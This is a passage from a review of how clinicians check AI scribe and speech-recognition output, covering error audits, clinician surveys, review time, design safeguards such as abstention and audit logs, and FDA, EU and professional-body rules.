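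Some physicians probably signed without reading the whole note. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left an obvious blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained these blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Physicians took a median of about 23 hours to sign a note, so many of them were reviewing their words a day later.

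These counts are probably too low. In a sample of 33 notes, each of the two people marking errors missed about 22% of the errors the other found, although most of the missed errors were minor. The researchers also used the transcriptionist's version as a guide when they prepared the reference transcripts, so they may have repeated some of its mistakes.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, rightly cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. Most of that fall happened before the physicians saw the notes, and their own review took the figure from 14.7% to 7.8%. A speech clinic usually has no transcriptionist, so it shouldn't expect a busy therapist to achieve the full reduction alone.

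The software in this study is a decade old, so its error rate is mainly of historical interest. Physicians' behavior may have changed less. The physicians in the study also had an easier job than a speech-language pathologist does, because they were checking their own fluent speech and knew what they had meant to say.

### Audits of AI scribes

A scribe that writes the note can make errors that dictation software could not. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, none of which involved a real patient. An AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each important error against the full transcript, and a third model settled their disagreements. At least one important error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes.

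The errors mostly involved allergies and medications, invented patient identities, and physical examinations that never took place. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't. The scribe's note still contained an examination section describing the patient's rash.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When the researchers gave the checking model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error, depending on the standard. A clinic therefore can't compare two scribes by their vendors' published error rates unless both vendors counted errors the same way.

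Clinicians confirmed most of the errors in the strict count. A physician on the research team, who didn't know which errors the models had upheld, confirmed 20 of those 21, and an independent clinician confirmed all 12 in another sample. But the physician also thought nine errors the models had rejected were real, so the strict count probably leaves out many real errors.

An audit by the province of Ontario's auditor found problems in tools that the government had already approved. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, had given every bidder the same two simulated recordings. Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the notes from the 20 scribes that won approval:

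- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed
- 9 invented information or added steps to the treatment plan
- 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests

Two recordings are too few to rank the products, but the notes from 12 of the 20 contained a wrong drug, which is clearly a poor result. Accuracy made up only 4% of the bidders' scores, and a scribe could be approved even if it scored zero for accuracy. The vendors also produced the notes without the evaluators watching. They had to attest that the notes were unedited, but they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

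Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, responded that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors had come up during testing, according to CP24 (2026). But the auditor had found that the software did not require doctors to confirm they had checked a note, so nobody was recording the review the government relied on.

The auditor praised England's National Health Service for telling its organizations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that none of the 27 scribes in use there is regulated as a medical device. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong. Official guidance is not enough to show what clinics are using.

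Except for Healthwatch's findings, these results describe drafts that no clinician had corrected, so they show how many errors a reviewer would have to find but not how many the reviewer would miss.

### What clinicians say about checking

In July 2026, the University of Cincinnati publicized a study arguing that medical speech-to-text tools need stronger human oversight. The study, *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (Elsayed, 2026), synthesizes research and policy documents from 2015 to 2025 and contains no new measurements. It argues that clinicians who are short of time check a draft less carefully when it looks good enough, and that the errors can then be copied into later notes. This argument is plausible and fits the experiments on automation bias, but the study doesn't establish how often the problem occurs.

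Elsayed's paper suggests that clinics set a minimum review covering items such as medications, problems, the plan and important negative findings. However, in the University of Cincinnati's *Is speech-to-text AI really reliable?* (2026), Elsayed says that someone needs to check the entire text. The shorter check is much more likely to fit into a working day, but it could miss an examination that the tool made up.

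Surveys show that many clinicians share these concerns about accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Ethical Considerations Among Speech-Language Pathologists in 2025*, 227 speech-language pathologists in Ohio reported using AI often and for many tasks. They cited doubts about accuracy and ethics as reasons to limit or avoid its use. They were evenly split on whether AI could match the work of an average clinician. The survey covered only one US state, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

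*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Speech and Language Therapy* (2026) surveyed 587 therapists and researchers in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Liechtenstein. About 65% were open-minded about AI, and all but 3% expected their field to use it. The most common concern, raised by 41%, was losing the human side of assessment and therapy. The survey covered mainly attitudes and expectations, so it offers little evidence about how therapists handle automatic transcripts.

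*Artificial Intelligence in Speech–Language Pathology Practice and Education* (Altaib, Alhaidar and colleagues, November 2026) reports a Saudi survey of 122 people, only 31 of whom were practicing clinicians. Another 75 were students and 16 were interns, so the survey is much weaker evidence about clinicians than its total sample size suggests. The researchers distributed it through WhatsApp, LinkedIn and professional contacts and asked people to pass it on, so they couldn't calculate a response rate. They warn that the sample may overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology.

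Nearly all the Saudi respondents (97.5%) had used ChatGPT, but they were cautious about using AI for assessment. When they were asked whether it could accurately analyze test scores, their most common answer was "might or might not". Only four of the 31 clinicians said their workplace had guidelines on AI. Sixteen respondents described the guidelines they had, and none mentioned rules for clinical use.

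Johnson, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, asked more directly about tools that record sessions. They interviewed 12 mental health professionals from their own professional networks. Seven mentioned the need to check AI output, and four had concerns about transcripts that were inaccurate or missed important details.

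The researchers then surveyed 278 professionals, whom they reached through posters, social media, newsletters and clinics. About 18% used AI to transcribe sessions every day, and another 33% did so weekly. These figures probably overstate use across Australia, since people who use AI had more reason to answer.

Fifty-seven percent of respondents were concerned about accuracy. But of the 207 who rated AI for transcription or note-taking, 68% thought it did better than a person. Someone who believes this may see little reason to replay the recording. The survey asked how often people used AI, how well it worked and what worried them, but not how often they checked its output.

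### What clinicians do with a draft

Research on actual edits shows that clinicians do correct important content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analyzed drafts from 200 appointments. The most common changes involved orders such as lab tests (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%), medications (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Changes to writing style were much less common (7.2%).

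This is reassuring about the clinicians' priorities, but edits show only what a clinician noticed. They also include improvements to drafts that weren't wrong, such as adding detail that a specialist would want.

Clinicians' own reports of errors have the same weakness. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Fox and colleagues report that 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and formally evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). The physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the evaluated notes. The true figure may be higher, because physicians who had forgotten something a patient said would be unlikely to notice that the draft had left it out. They may still have reviewed the other notes, since formal evaluation is extra work on top of ordinary review.

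A clear draft may also seem more accurate than it is. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, a small usability study, physicians and psychologists rated AI notes highly for clarity and consistency and somewhat lower for accuracy and thoroughness. A clinician in a hurry can see at a glance whether a note is clear, but has to compare it with what happened in the appointment to judge its accuracy.

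None of these studies measured how many errors speech-language pathologists miss when they correct transcripts of their own patients. The dictation study is the closest substitute.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

AI scribes can save time even when clinicians edit the drafts. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe reduced documentation time at its authors' cardiology clinic by about 30% per visit. This figure comes from the clinic's own first evaluation, so it is encouraging but not a firm estimate.

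The cardiologists also describe some errors that are much harder for a reviewer to catch than others. The scribe turned the heart drug nebivolol into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun", which nobody would overlook. After another patient described a history of cancer, it wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy". That sentence would look normal in many medical records, so to catch the error, a cardiologist would have to remember that nobody had given this advice.

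Older dictation software did not always save time. Zhou and colleagues cite an Australian study in which emergency department clinicians took 18% longer to write notes with automatic speech recognition than with a keyboard and mouse.

The Danish researcher Silja Vase spent two years observing doctors, secretaries and IT staff who used speech recognition at a hospital. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI was supposed to ease doctors’ workload* (2026), the doctors stopped to correct errors more than 40 times per shift on average. The hospital gave them no extra time for these corrections. Such tools also sometimes save far less money than promised.

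Some of the saved work also moved from medical secretaries to doctors. The secretaries had scheduled X-rays and other tests while transcribing the doctors' notes, and when the software took over transcription, the doctors had to do the scheduling. A study that timed only the writing of notes would not have measured this added work.

The doctors' corrections were also supposed to improve the software, but the doctors couldn't see whether they did. In one department, an unnoticed technical fault kept the corrections from reaching the vendor for a year.

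The more thoroughly clinicians review an AI draft, the less time it saves them. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft, and notes that researchers seldom measure editing time. Suppose a speech-language pathologist takes ten minutes to write a note after a 30-minute session. Editing a draft from memory in 4.5 minutes would save 5.5 minutes. Replaying the whole session to check the draft would take three times as long as writing the note by hand, so few clinicians would do it.

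Because the pathologist was in the room, they may be able to check most of a drafted therapy note from memory. Memory is less reliable for details such as how many of 50 attempts at a "k" were correct. The pathologist could tally these during the session and then compare the tally with the draft in seconds.

Replaying the recording to correct a draft would take up the time saved on an ordinary note, but it makes sense for a language sample, because the clinician needs an exact transcript and would otherwise have to type it all by hand. In the research settings described earlier, correcting a draft took much less time than typing by hand, even with careful listening.

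Clinicians may not have time for even a short review. A school may have one speech-language pathologist for hundreds of children, according to Stanford HAI. If a pathologist has eight sessions a day and spends 4.5 minutes editing each note, the editing takes 36 minutes. With only 20 minutes free, the pathologist could spend 2.5 minutes on each note, or edit about half of them properly and sign the rest without a full edit.

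Managers can also fill the time a tool saves with more sessions. If a tool saves 5.5 minutes per note, it saves 44 minutes over eight notes, enough for another half-hour session and its note. Each extra session adds a draft to check and leaves less time to check the others. Altaib and colleagues summarize a survey and online study of US speech-language pathologists in which participants were already worried that employers would use AI to justify hiring too few clinicians.

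Clinicians may want to use the saved time to recover from sessions. One Australian counselor told Johnson and colleagues that clinicians need half an hour to recover after a demanding session, and that writing case notes "eats away that time". If the clinic schedules no separate time for review, carefully checking the tool's output also takes up part of that half hour.

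## Design principles and rules that keep clinicians in control

A therapist with only a few minutes to check a draft can still catch a serious error if the software makes the error quick to find and hear. Most design remedies start from this idea. Developers have built several, and researchers have tested some for accuracy or ease of use, but the tests seldom measured whether clinicians using them missed fewer errors.

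### Linking every word to the recording

When the software transcribes "jump" as "jumped", a clinician can catch the error only by listening, and searching a 30-minute recording for one verb takes too long. If the software stores the start and end time of each word, the clinician can click on "jumped" and hear it at once.

Batchalign stores these times, but in its 2023 evaluation they were right for about 85% of the sampled words from people with cognitive impairment, so a click would miss the word about one time in seven. Playing an extra second of audio on either side would probably fix many of these misses.

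Clinicians have asked for this kind of playback. Vinet, Dillenbourg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation*, built a web tool for pathologists who treat dysarthria remotely. A patient reads set words and sentences aloud, Whisper transcribes them, and the display shows correctly recognized words in green and the others in red. The software also calculates how intelligible the patient is:

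intelligibility score = 1 − average word error rate

If the word error rate (WER) averages 20%, the score is 80%.

The researchers compared Whisper with eight untrained listeners on recordings of three stroke patients. Whisper was often about as accurate as the listeners, but it did worse than all eight on one patient's sentences. None of the listeners was a native English speaker, which may have made Whisper look better than it is.

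Eight speech-language pathologists then tried the tool on recordings from a public database and gave it an average of 88.4 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. After revisions, a second group of four or five (the article gives both numbers) gave it 91.7. The first group rated the accuracy of the intelligibility score only 3.13 out of 5, which Vinet and colleagues blame on a fault that made the software miss clearly spoken words. They made 14 fixes and improvements, but they report no second-round question about accuracy.

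The second group wanted to play the audio from the results page so they could compare the score with what they heard. This feature is still a proposal, and the study didn't test whether the pathologists noticed wrong scores.

The main drawback of linking words to sound is the risk to patients' privacy, because the clinic has to keep recordings that can identify them. The UK's Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists (RCSLT) states in *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) that therapists must not put identifiable recordings or transcripts into a tool unless their organization has formally approved it for secure clinical use.

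### Keeping disfluencies and marking doubtful words

A clinical tool should store every "um", repetition and false start, even if it can also display a tidier version, because software can't restore these disfluencies from a cleaned transcript. Researchers have tested two ways to preserve them, CrisperWhisper and a prompt for Whisper, and each at least halved the error rate on filled pauses. However, the resulting transcripts are harder to read and may contain "um"s that nobody said.

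There is less evidence for marking doubtful words. Rev AI's confidence scores missed many errors and flagged many correct words. Another option is to mark the words on which two speech recognition models disagree. This could work better, but it would miss errors that both models make. For example, two versions of the same model may both write "jumped" when the child said "jump".

*Enhancing the Trust of SLPs Towards AI-Based Speech Therapy Tools* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes highlighting the part of a word that the patient mispronounced, instead of just marking the word incorrect. It also proposes a prominent warning when noise prevents the software from analyzing a recording, and published error rates with explanations that clinicians can understand. These ideas are sensible, but the authors haven't tested them. Highlighting could also lead a clinician to skip unmarked words.

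### Leaving unreliable speech untranscribed

Automatic speech recognition usually produces text for every stretch of speech, however poor the recording. A system that abstains leaves a stretch blank when the transcript would probably be wrong, so the clinician finds a gap to fill instead of a plausible mistake.

Kocharov and colleagues tested abstention on their daylong recordings of young children. They used 8,570 utterances that people had already transcribed and ran both a small and a large version of Whisper on each one. A set of classifiers then estimated whether the larger model's transcript was reliable. They used several clues:

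- how much the two transcripts differed
- how confident each model was
- how well the words matched the sound when another program aligned them
- how long the utterance was and how many words the transcript contained

The classifiers learned from the human transcripts which combinations of clues were associated with a word error rate (WER) below 30%. The software kept a transcript only if the classifiers' average confidence was high enough. The researchers trained the classifiers on three collections of recordings and tested them on a fourth, repeating this until each collection had been the test set.

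| Confidence required | Share of speech transcribed | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 100% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 6% |

At the main setting of 0.6, at least half of the transcripts the software kept were perfect, but about one in five still had a WER above 30%. These results also depended on people marking where each utterance began and who was speaking. When software did this marking too, it kept 22% to 32% of the speech, depending on the collection, and the mean WER was between 18% and 33%.

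This is good evidence that abstention can work, but only for adults' speech. The researchers left out the children's own speech because ASR is much less accurate on it, so a clinic assessing a child can use the same approach but can't rely on these figures.

Abstention also misses many normalization errors. The researchers examined 200 utterances that the software had kept even though Whisper's transcript differed from the human transcript. In 84 of them, Whisper had made the speech more grammatical or complete.

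Someone has to transcribe the speech that the software leaves out. The speech it keeps may also be unrepresentative. If it leaves out a child's longest and most confused sentences, the average for the others will make the child's language look better than it is. A tool should therefore calculate a score only after a person has transcribed the missing speech, or at least show how much speech the score leaves out.

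### Rechecking the likeliest mistakes

Some software rechecks doubtful words automatically. Hippocratic AI's software talks to patients by phone, and many of the patients' answers are single words. In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) explain that ASR easily confuses "no" with "now" and "five" with "fine". Whenever an answer is transcribed as a single word, the software lists similar-sounding words, and a second model chooses the one that best fits the conversation. This check adds about a tenth of a second.

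Hippocratic AI, the developer, reports that its own system with the recheck added had a 0.2% error rate on single words, compared with 2.4% for another company's speech recognition system. Because the figures come from different systems, the recheck may not account for all of the difference.

When uncertainty remains, the software asks the patient a specific question, for instance to confirm a drug's name, instead of asking them to repeat everything. The company says misunderstandings fell from 16.3% to 2.0% with its newer system.

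Rechecking against context suits a call about medication, where the aim is to find out what the patient meant, but it could do harm in a speech assessment. If a child looks at a picture of a rabbit and says "wabbit", choosing the word that best fits the context, "rabbit", would erase the speech error. A speech clinic could use the recheck to flag the word for a clinician and leave the transcript unchanged, but this proposal still needs testing.

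### Recording the clinician's judgment first

The experiments on wrong advice showed that clinicians tend to move toward an automatic answer once they have seen it. A tool can reduce this influence by hiding its result until the clinician has entered a judgment. The clinic then has two fairly independent assessments and a record of any change the clinician makes after seeing the result.

The evidence for this is indirect. The medical students in Hayden and colleagues' study ranked their diagnoses before they used the chatbot, and some still became less accurate. Recording a judgment first doesn't stop people from following bad advice, but it shows when they have changed their minds. A proper test would randomly assign clinicians to see the software's result before or after making their own judgment.

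To make an independent transcript, a clinician would have to type it all by hand, which takes time and defeats the purpose of the tool. A brief judgment is more practical, such as whether a child's speech raises concern, or a tally of correct "k" sounds made during the session.

### Making corrections quick and useful

Clinicians have little reason to correct a transcript if the score stays the same afterward. The software should therefore recalculate the grammar labels and measures after each correction and show which results have changed. Language Explorer lets clinicians change words and labels, but researchers have not shown that instant recalculation improves decisions. It may introduce a bias, because a clinician who watches a score approach the cutoff for therapy could let the score influence how they interpret the next unclear word. Hiding the cutoff until the clinician has finished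 editing would reduce that risk.

*Virtual Speech Therapist* (Sheikh, Marmaroli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to therapy plans for people who stutter. The software labels the disfluencies in a recording and transcribes the speech. A language model drafts a plan from the labels and transcript, and the same model, with different instructions, criticizes the draft. After two rounds of revision, a clinician can approve the plan, reject it or ask for changes, in which case the software writes a new version and the clinician decides again.

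The evaluation used 16 recordings of adults from one author's clinic. That author, a speech-language pathologist, reviewed all the plans and knew that software had written them. The clinician's feedback led to changes in four plans, mainly because they focused on fluency techniques before addressing fear, avoidance and physical struggle. In one case, the software had labeled fillers as prolongations, and the clinician suspected that the speaker was using the fillers to avoid stuttering.

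The revised plans followed the clinician's feedback, which shows that a specialist can redirect the system. The evaluation didn't test whether other clinicians would notice the same problems, and no client received a plan, so it is unknown whether the plans would help anyone.

The system also passes some preventable errors on to the clinician. Its F1 score for detecting blocks was only 32%, and it can't detect silent ones at all. It labels its confidence as high, medium or low, but still writes a plan when confidence is low. The interface also has fields for patient information, but in the version tested this information never reached the language model. A clinician who entered the patient's age could reasonably assume that the plan took it into account.

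### Saving the original and corrected versions

If a corrected transcript replaces the draft, the clinic can't later work out whether an error came from the software or the reviewer. A log should keep both transcripts, along with the software version, the time of each change and who made it. Zhou and colleagues had the draft, the edited version and the signed version of dictated notes, so they could measure what physicians corrected.

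Logs are a tested research method, but their value as a safeguard in clinics is unproven. They show only the errors that someone corrected, so a log with no changes could mean either a perfect draft or a reviewer who didn't read it. Recording how much audio the reviewer played would help distinguish the two. But staff may dislike such close monitoring, and a manager could misuse the figures to push reviewers to work faster.

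### Limiting who the tool is for

A tool that works well for adults with mild cognitive impairment can work badly for people with severe aphasia. Before analyzing a recording, the software could have the clinician enter the patient's age, languages and suspected disorder, and the purpose of the assessment. It would then block or warn against uses that its developers haven't tested. A clinic might allow automatic transcription for counting words but not for judging speech sounds.

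Differences in accuracy between groups are well established, but there is little evidence on whether blocking or warning changes what clinicians do. RCSLT tells therapists to expect lower accuracy in multilingual settings, with atypical speech and with any speech unlike the training data, conditions that apply to a large share of their patients.

Strict limits on automated screening could leave the people who most need help waiting longest. RCSLT says that clients should be able to receive support directly from a therapist and must not have to accept an AI tool instead. A clinic that excludes some patients from automated screening needs to reserve enough appointments to screen them in person.

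### Checking samples and monitoring updates

An update can change a tool's errors without anyone in the clinic noticing. A clinic can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of recordings with expert transcripts and testing each new version on them before using it with patients. At 11 minutes of work per minute of speech, transcribing 30 five-minute recordings would take 27.5 hours. The clinic would transcribe the recordings only once, and each later test would take little staff time.

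A fixed test set won't show whether reviewers have become less careful or the clinic's mix of patients has changed. A second person has to check a random sample of reviewed transcripts against the audio to detect those changes. Both methods are standard ways to measure errors, but their effect on patient safety in speech clinics is untested.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the software after launch. Some may have had one without reporting it, so the article's title overstates the evidence.

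### Safety gates that a good average can't offset

A clinic also has to decide which test results would stop it from using a tool. Averages are a poor basis for this decision because they can hide failures on the answers that matter most. Suppose a phone assistant correctly understands 990 of 1,000 routine answers but only 6 of 10 descriptions of a dangerous symptom. Its overall accuracy would still be 98.6%.

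In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes safety gates. Before testing, the developers state what the tool is for, and clinicians decide which failures would be critical. Good results elsewhere can't make up for failing a gate. In Hussein's hypothetical example, the tool misses a warning sign during a Somali-speaking patient's follow-up conversation after surgery. That failure could stop the clinic from using the tool even if its average results were good.

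The proposal covers the whole path from what the patient says to what they do next, including whether the tool preserves the patient's meaning, whether its advice fits local care, whether a human can realistically take over, and whether the patient understands the spoken answer and can act on it. Hussein calls the framework untested and doesn't propose universal thresholds.

In Ontario, an AI scribe could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. Requiring a minimum accuracy score would have excluded any product that scored zero.

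Gates need many test cases. If a tool makes no critical errors in 30 tests, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. Most speech clinics couldn't collect that many examples of a rare symptom, so developers or groups of clinics would have to collect them.

Approval requirements can also exclude a tool that is flawed but better than what patients have now. If a district has no one to screen children, a tool that misses a fifth of language disorders could still help many of them. The district should compare the tool with its existing service as well as with a fixed standard, and tell families that a child can pass the screen and still need an assessment.

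### A screening example

Suppose a school screens six-year-olds by asking each child to retell a story about something that happened yesterday. The software counts how often the child uses the regular past-tense ending where it is needed, and suggests a referral if the figure is below 80%. The clinician could intervene at several points for one child:

1. **Recording.** The clinician plays a few seconds and can ask for a new recording if other children are talking in the background.
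2. **Eligibility.** The clinician checks which languages and dialects the child speaks. Some English dialects allow speakers to leave off the past-tense ending, so the clinician would assess a child who speaks one of them in person.
3. **Transcription.** The software finds 19 verbs that need the ending. It leaves three untranscribed because the sound is unclear, and it writes the ending on 14 of the other 16. That would give a score of 88%, which is a pass.
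4. **First judgment.** Before seeing the score, the clinician listens to one minute of the story and enters "some concern".
5. **Correction.** Because this judgment conflicts with the score, the clinician clicks on all 19 verbs and listens. The child left off five of the 14 endings in the draft but used one on a verb that the software hadn't transcribed. The child therefore used the ending on 10 of 19 verbs, and the score falls to 53%.
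6. **Decision.** The software now suggests a referral. The clinician can accept or reject the suggestion or collect another sample, and the school contacts the family only after that decision.
7. **Record.** The log keeps both scores, the corrections and the clinician's reason for the referral.

If the clinician had checked only the children the software flagged, this child would have passed and nobody would have listened to the recording. The clinician catches the error by listening to each recording for a minute, which takes about 17 hours for 1,000 children, not counting time for corrections. A school could instead check recordings from a random tenth of the children who pass. That would help it estimate how many children the tool misses, but it would find only about a tenth of those children.

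### Guidance from professional bodies

The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) leaves responsibility with the clinician. ASHA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Clinicians in Audiology and Speech-Language Pathology* says that AI can't replace a speech-language pathologist and that claims that an AI tool is effective need evidence. Clinicians have an ethical duty to evaluate the technology they use.

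ASHA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Considerations* advises clinicians to read the terms of use, understand the tool's limits, check the text for missing information and correct its errors before signing or sharing a document that AI has written. This is good advice for a therapy note, but for a language sample the clinician also needs to replay the recording.

According to the careers article *Is AI Coming for Speech Therapy Jobs?*, ASHA told the US Department of Education in August 2025 that licensed providers should have "ultimate decision-making authority" over AI in care.

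In its May 2026 guidance, RCSLT says therapists should verify all AI output before using it and can't delegate responsibility for a clinical decision to a tool. They should seek informed consent when AI directly influences an assessment, and their reports should identify any important parts that AI produced. A tool that supports diagnosis, assessment or treatment must also meet medical device standards.

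The guidance also requires employers to involve therapists early, assess the risks, run a pilot or evaluation and set up a clear way to report incidents. It doesn't specify how much time therapists should have for checking, which may matter more than any of these requirements.

### FDA guidance and the EU AI Act

In the United States, the rules depend partly on whether clinicians can check the software's reasoning. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, explains which tools fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the result as two groups of tools, one exempt from device regulation and the other regulated by the FDA.

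Software must meet four conditions to be exempt. The one most relevant to oversight, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient.

Many speech tools probably don't qualify for the exemption. CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation, says software that analyzes medical images, signals or patterns is likely to count as a device. A classifier that estimates depression from the sound of a patient's vowels would probably count as one. It would also have trouble meeting the condition on independent review, because a clinician can't tell by listening why the software produced a probability of 65%.

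According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that exempt software come with a statement of its intended use, patient population and required inputs, and a plain-language description of how its developers built and tested it. This information would help a clinic set limits by patient group. National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when it judges whether independent review is possible. Considering urgency is sensible because an explanation is of little use to a clinician who has no time to read it.

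Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the risk of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

These requirements don't apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the section of the Act that contains Article 14. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in education or employment, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. A diagnostic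 speech tool that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. A plain transcription tool may not count as high-risk.

### Who is responsible when a reviewed output is wrong

Both professional bodies' guidance makes clinicians responsible for decisions they base on a wrong transcript or score. Blaming the software would not be an adequate defense to a complaint about professional conduct.

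Legal liability depends on the country and the facts. A court might hold the clinician liable for careless review, the employer for an unsafe system of work, or the developer for a defective product or misleading claims. More than one could be liable for the same error. A log of what the software produced and what the reviewer changed would help establish what happened.

Critics argue that required sign-offs make the clinician take the blame without making the patient safer, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Ontario's government relied on a review by doctors that nobody recorded, and some physicians in the dictation study signed notes that still contained obvious blanks.

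The FDA's exemption has a similar weakness. It depends on whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and doesn't require evidence that they do so in practice. A developer can therefore avoid device regulation partly because clinicians are expected to catch the tool's errors.

However, sign-off can be useful. The physicians in the dictation study removed about half of the remaining clinically significant errors before they signed. A signature also gives the family a named person who can explain the decision and change it.

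Hammond argues in *Recognizing the Risks of Speech-to-Text in Medicine and Acting on Them* that any human reviewer in a system has to play "a substantive role". A clinic can check this by planting errors for its reviewers to find. If they catch very few, the clinic should give them more time or better access to the audio, or stop presenting their signature as a safeguard.

Clinicians can fairly be held responsible for errors they had the time, evidence and authority to correct. A speech-language pathologist who had the recording and 20 free minutes but didn't listen to it should answer for the mistake. If someone had set the tool to delete the audio, or a manager had scheduled another child immediately afterward, most of the responsibility should fall on them.
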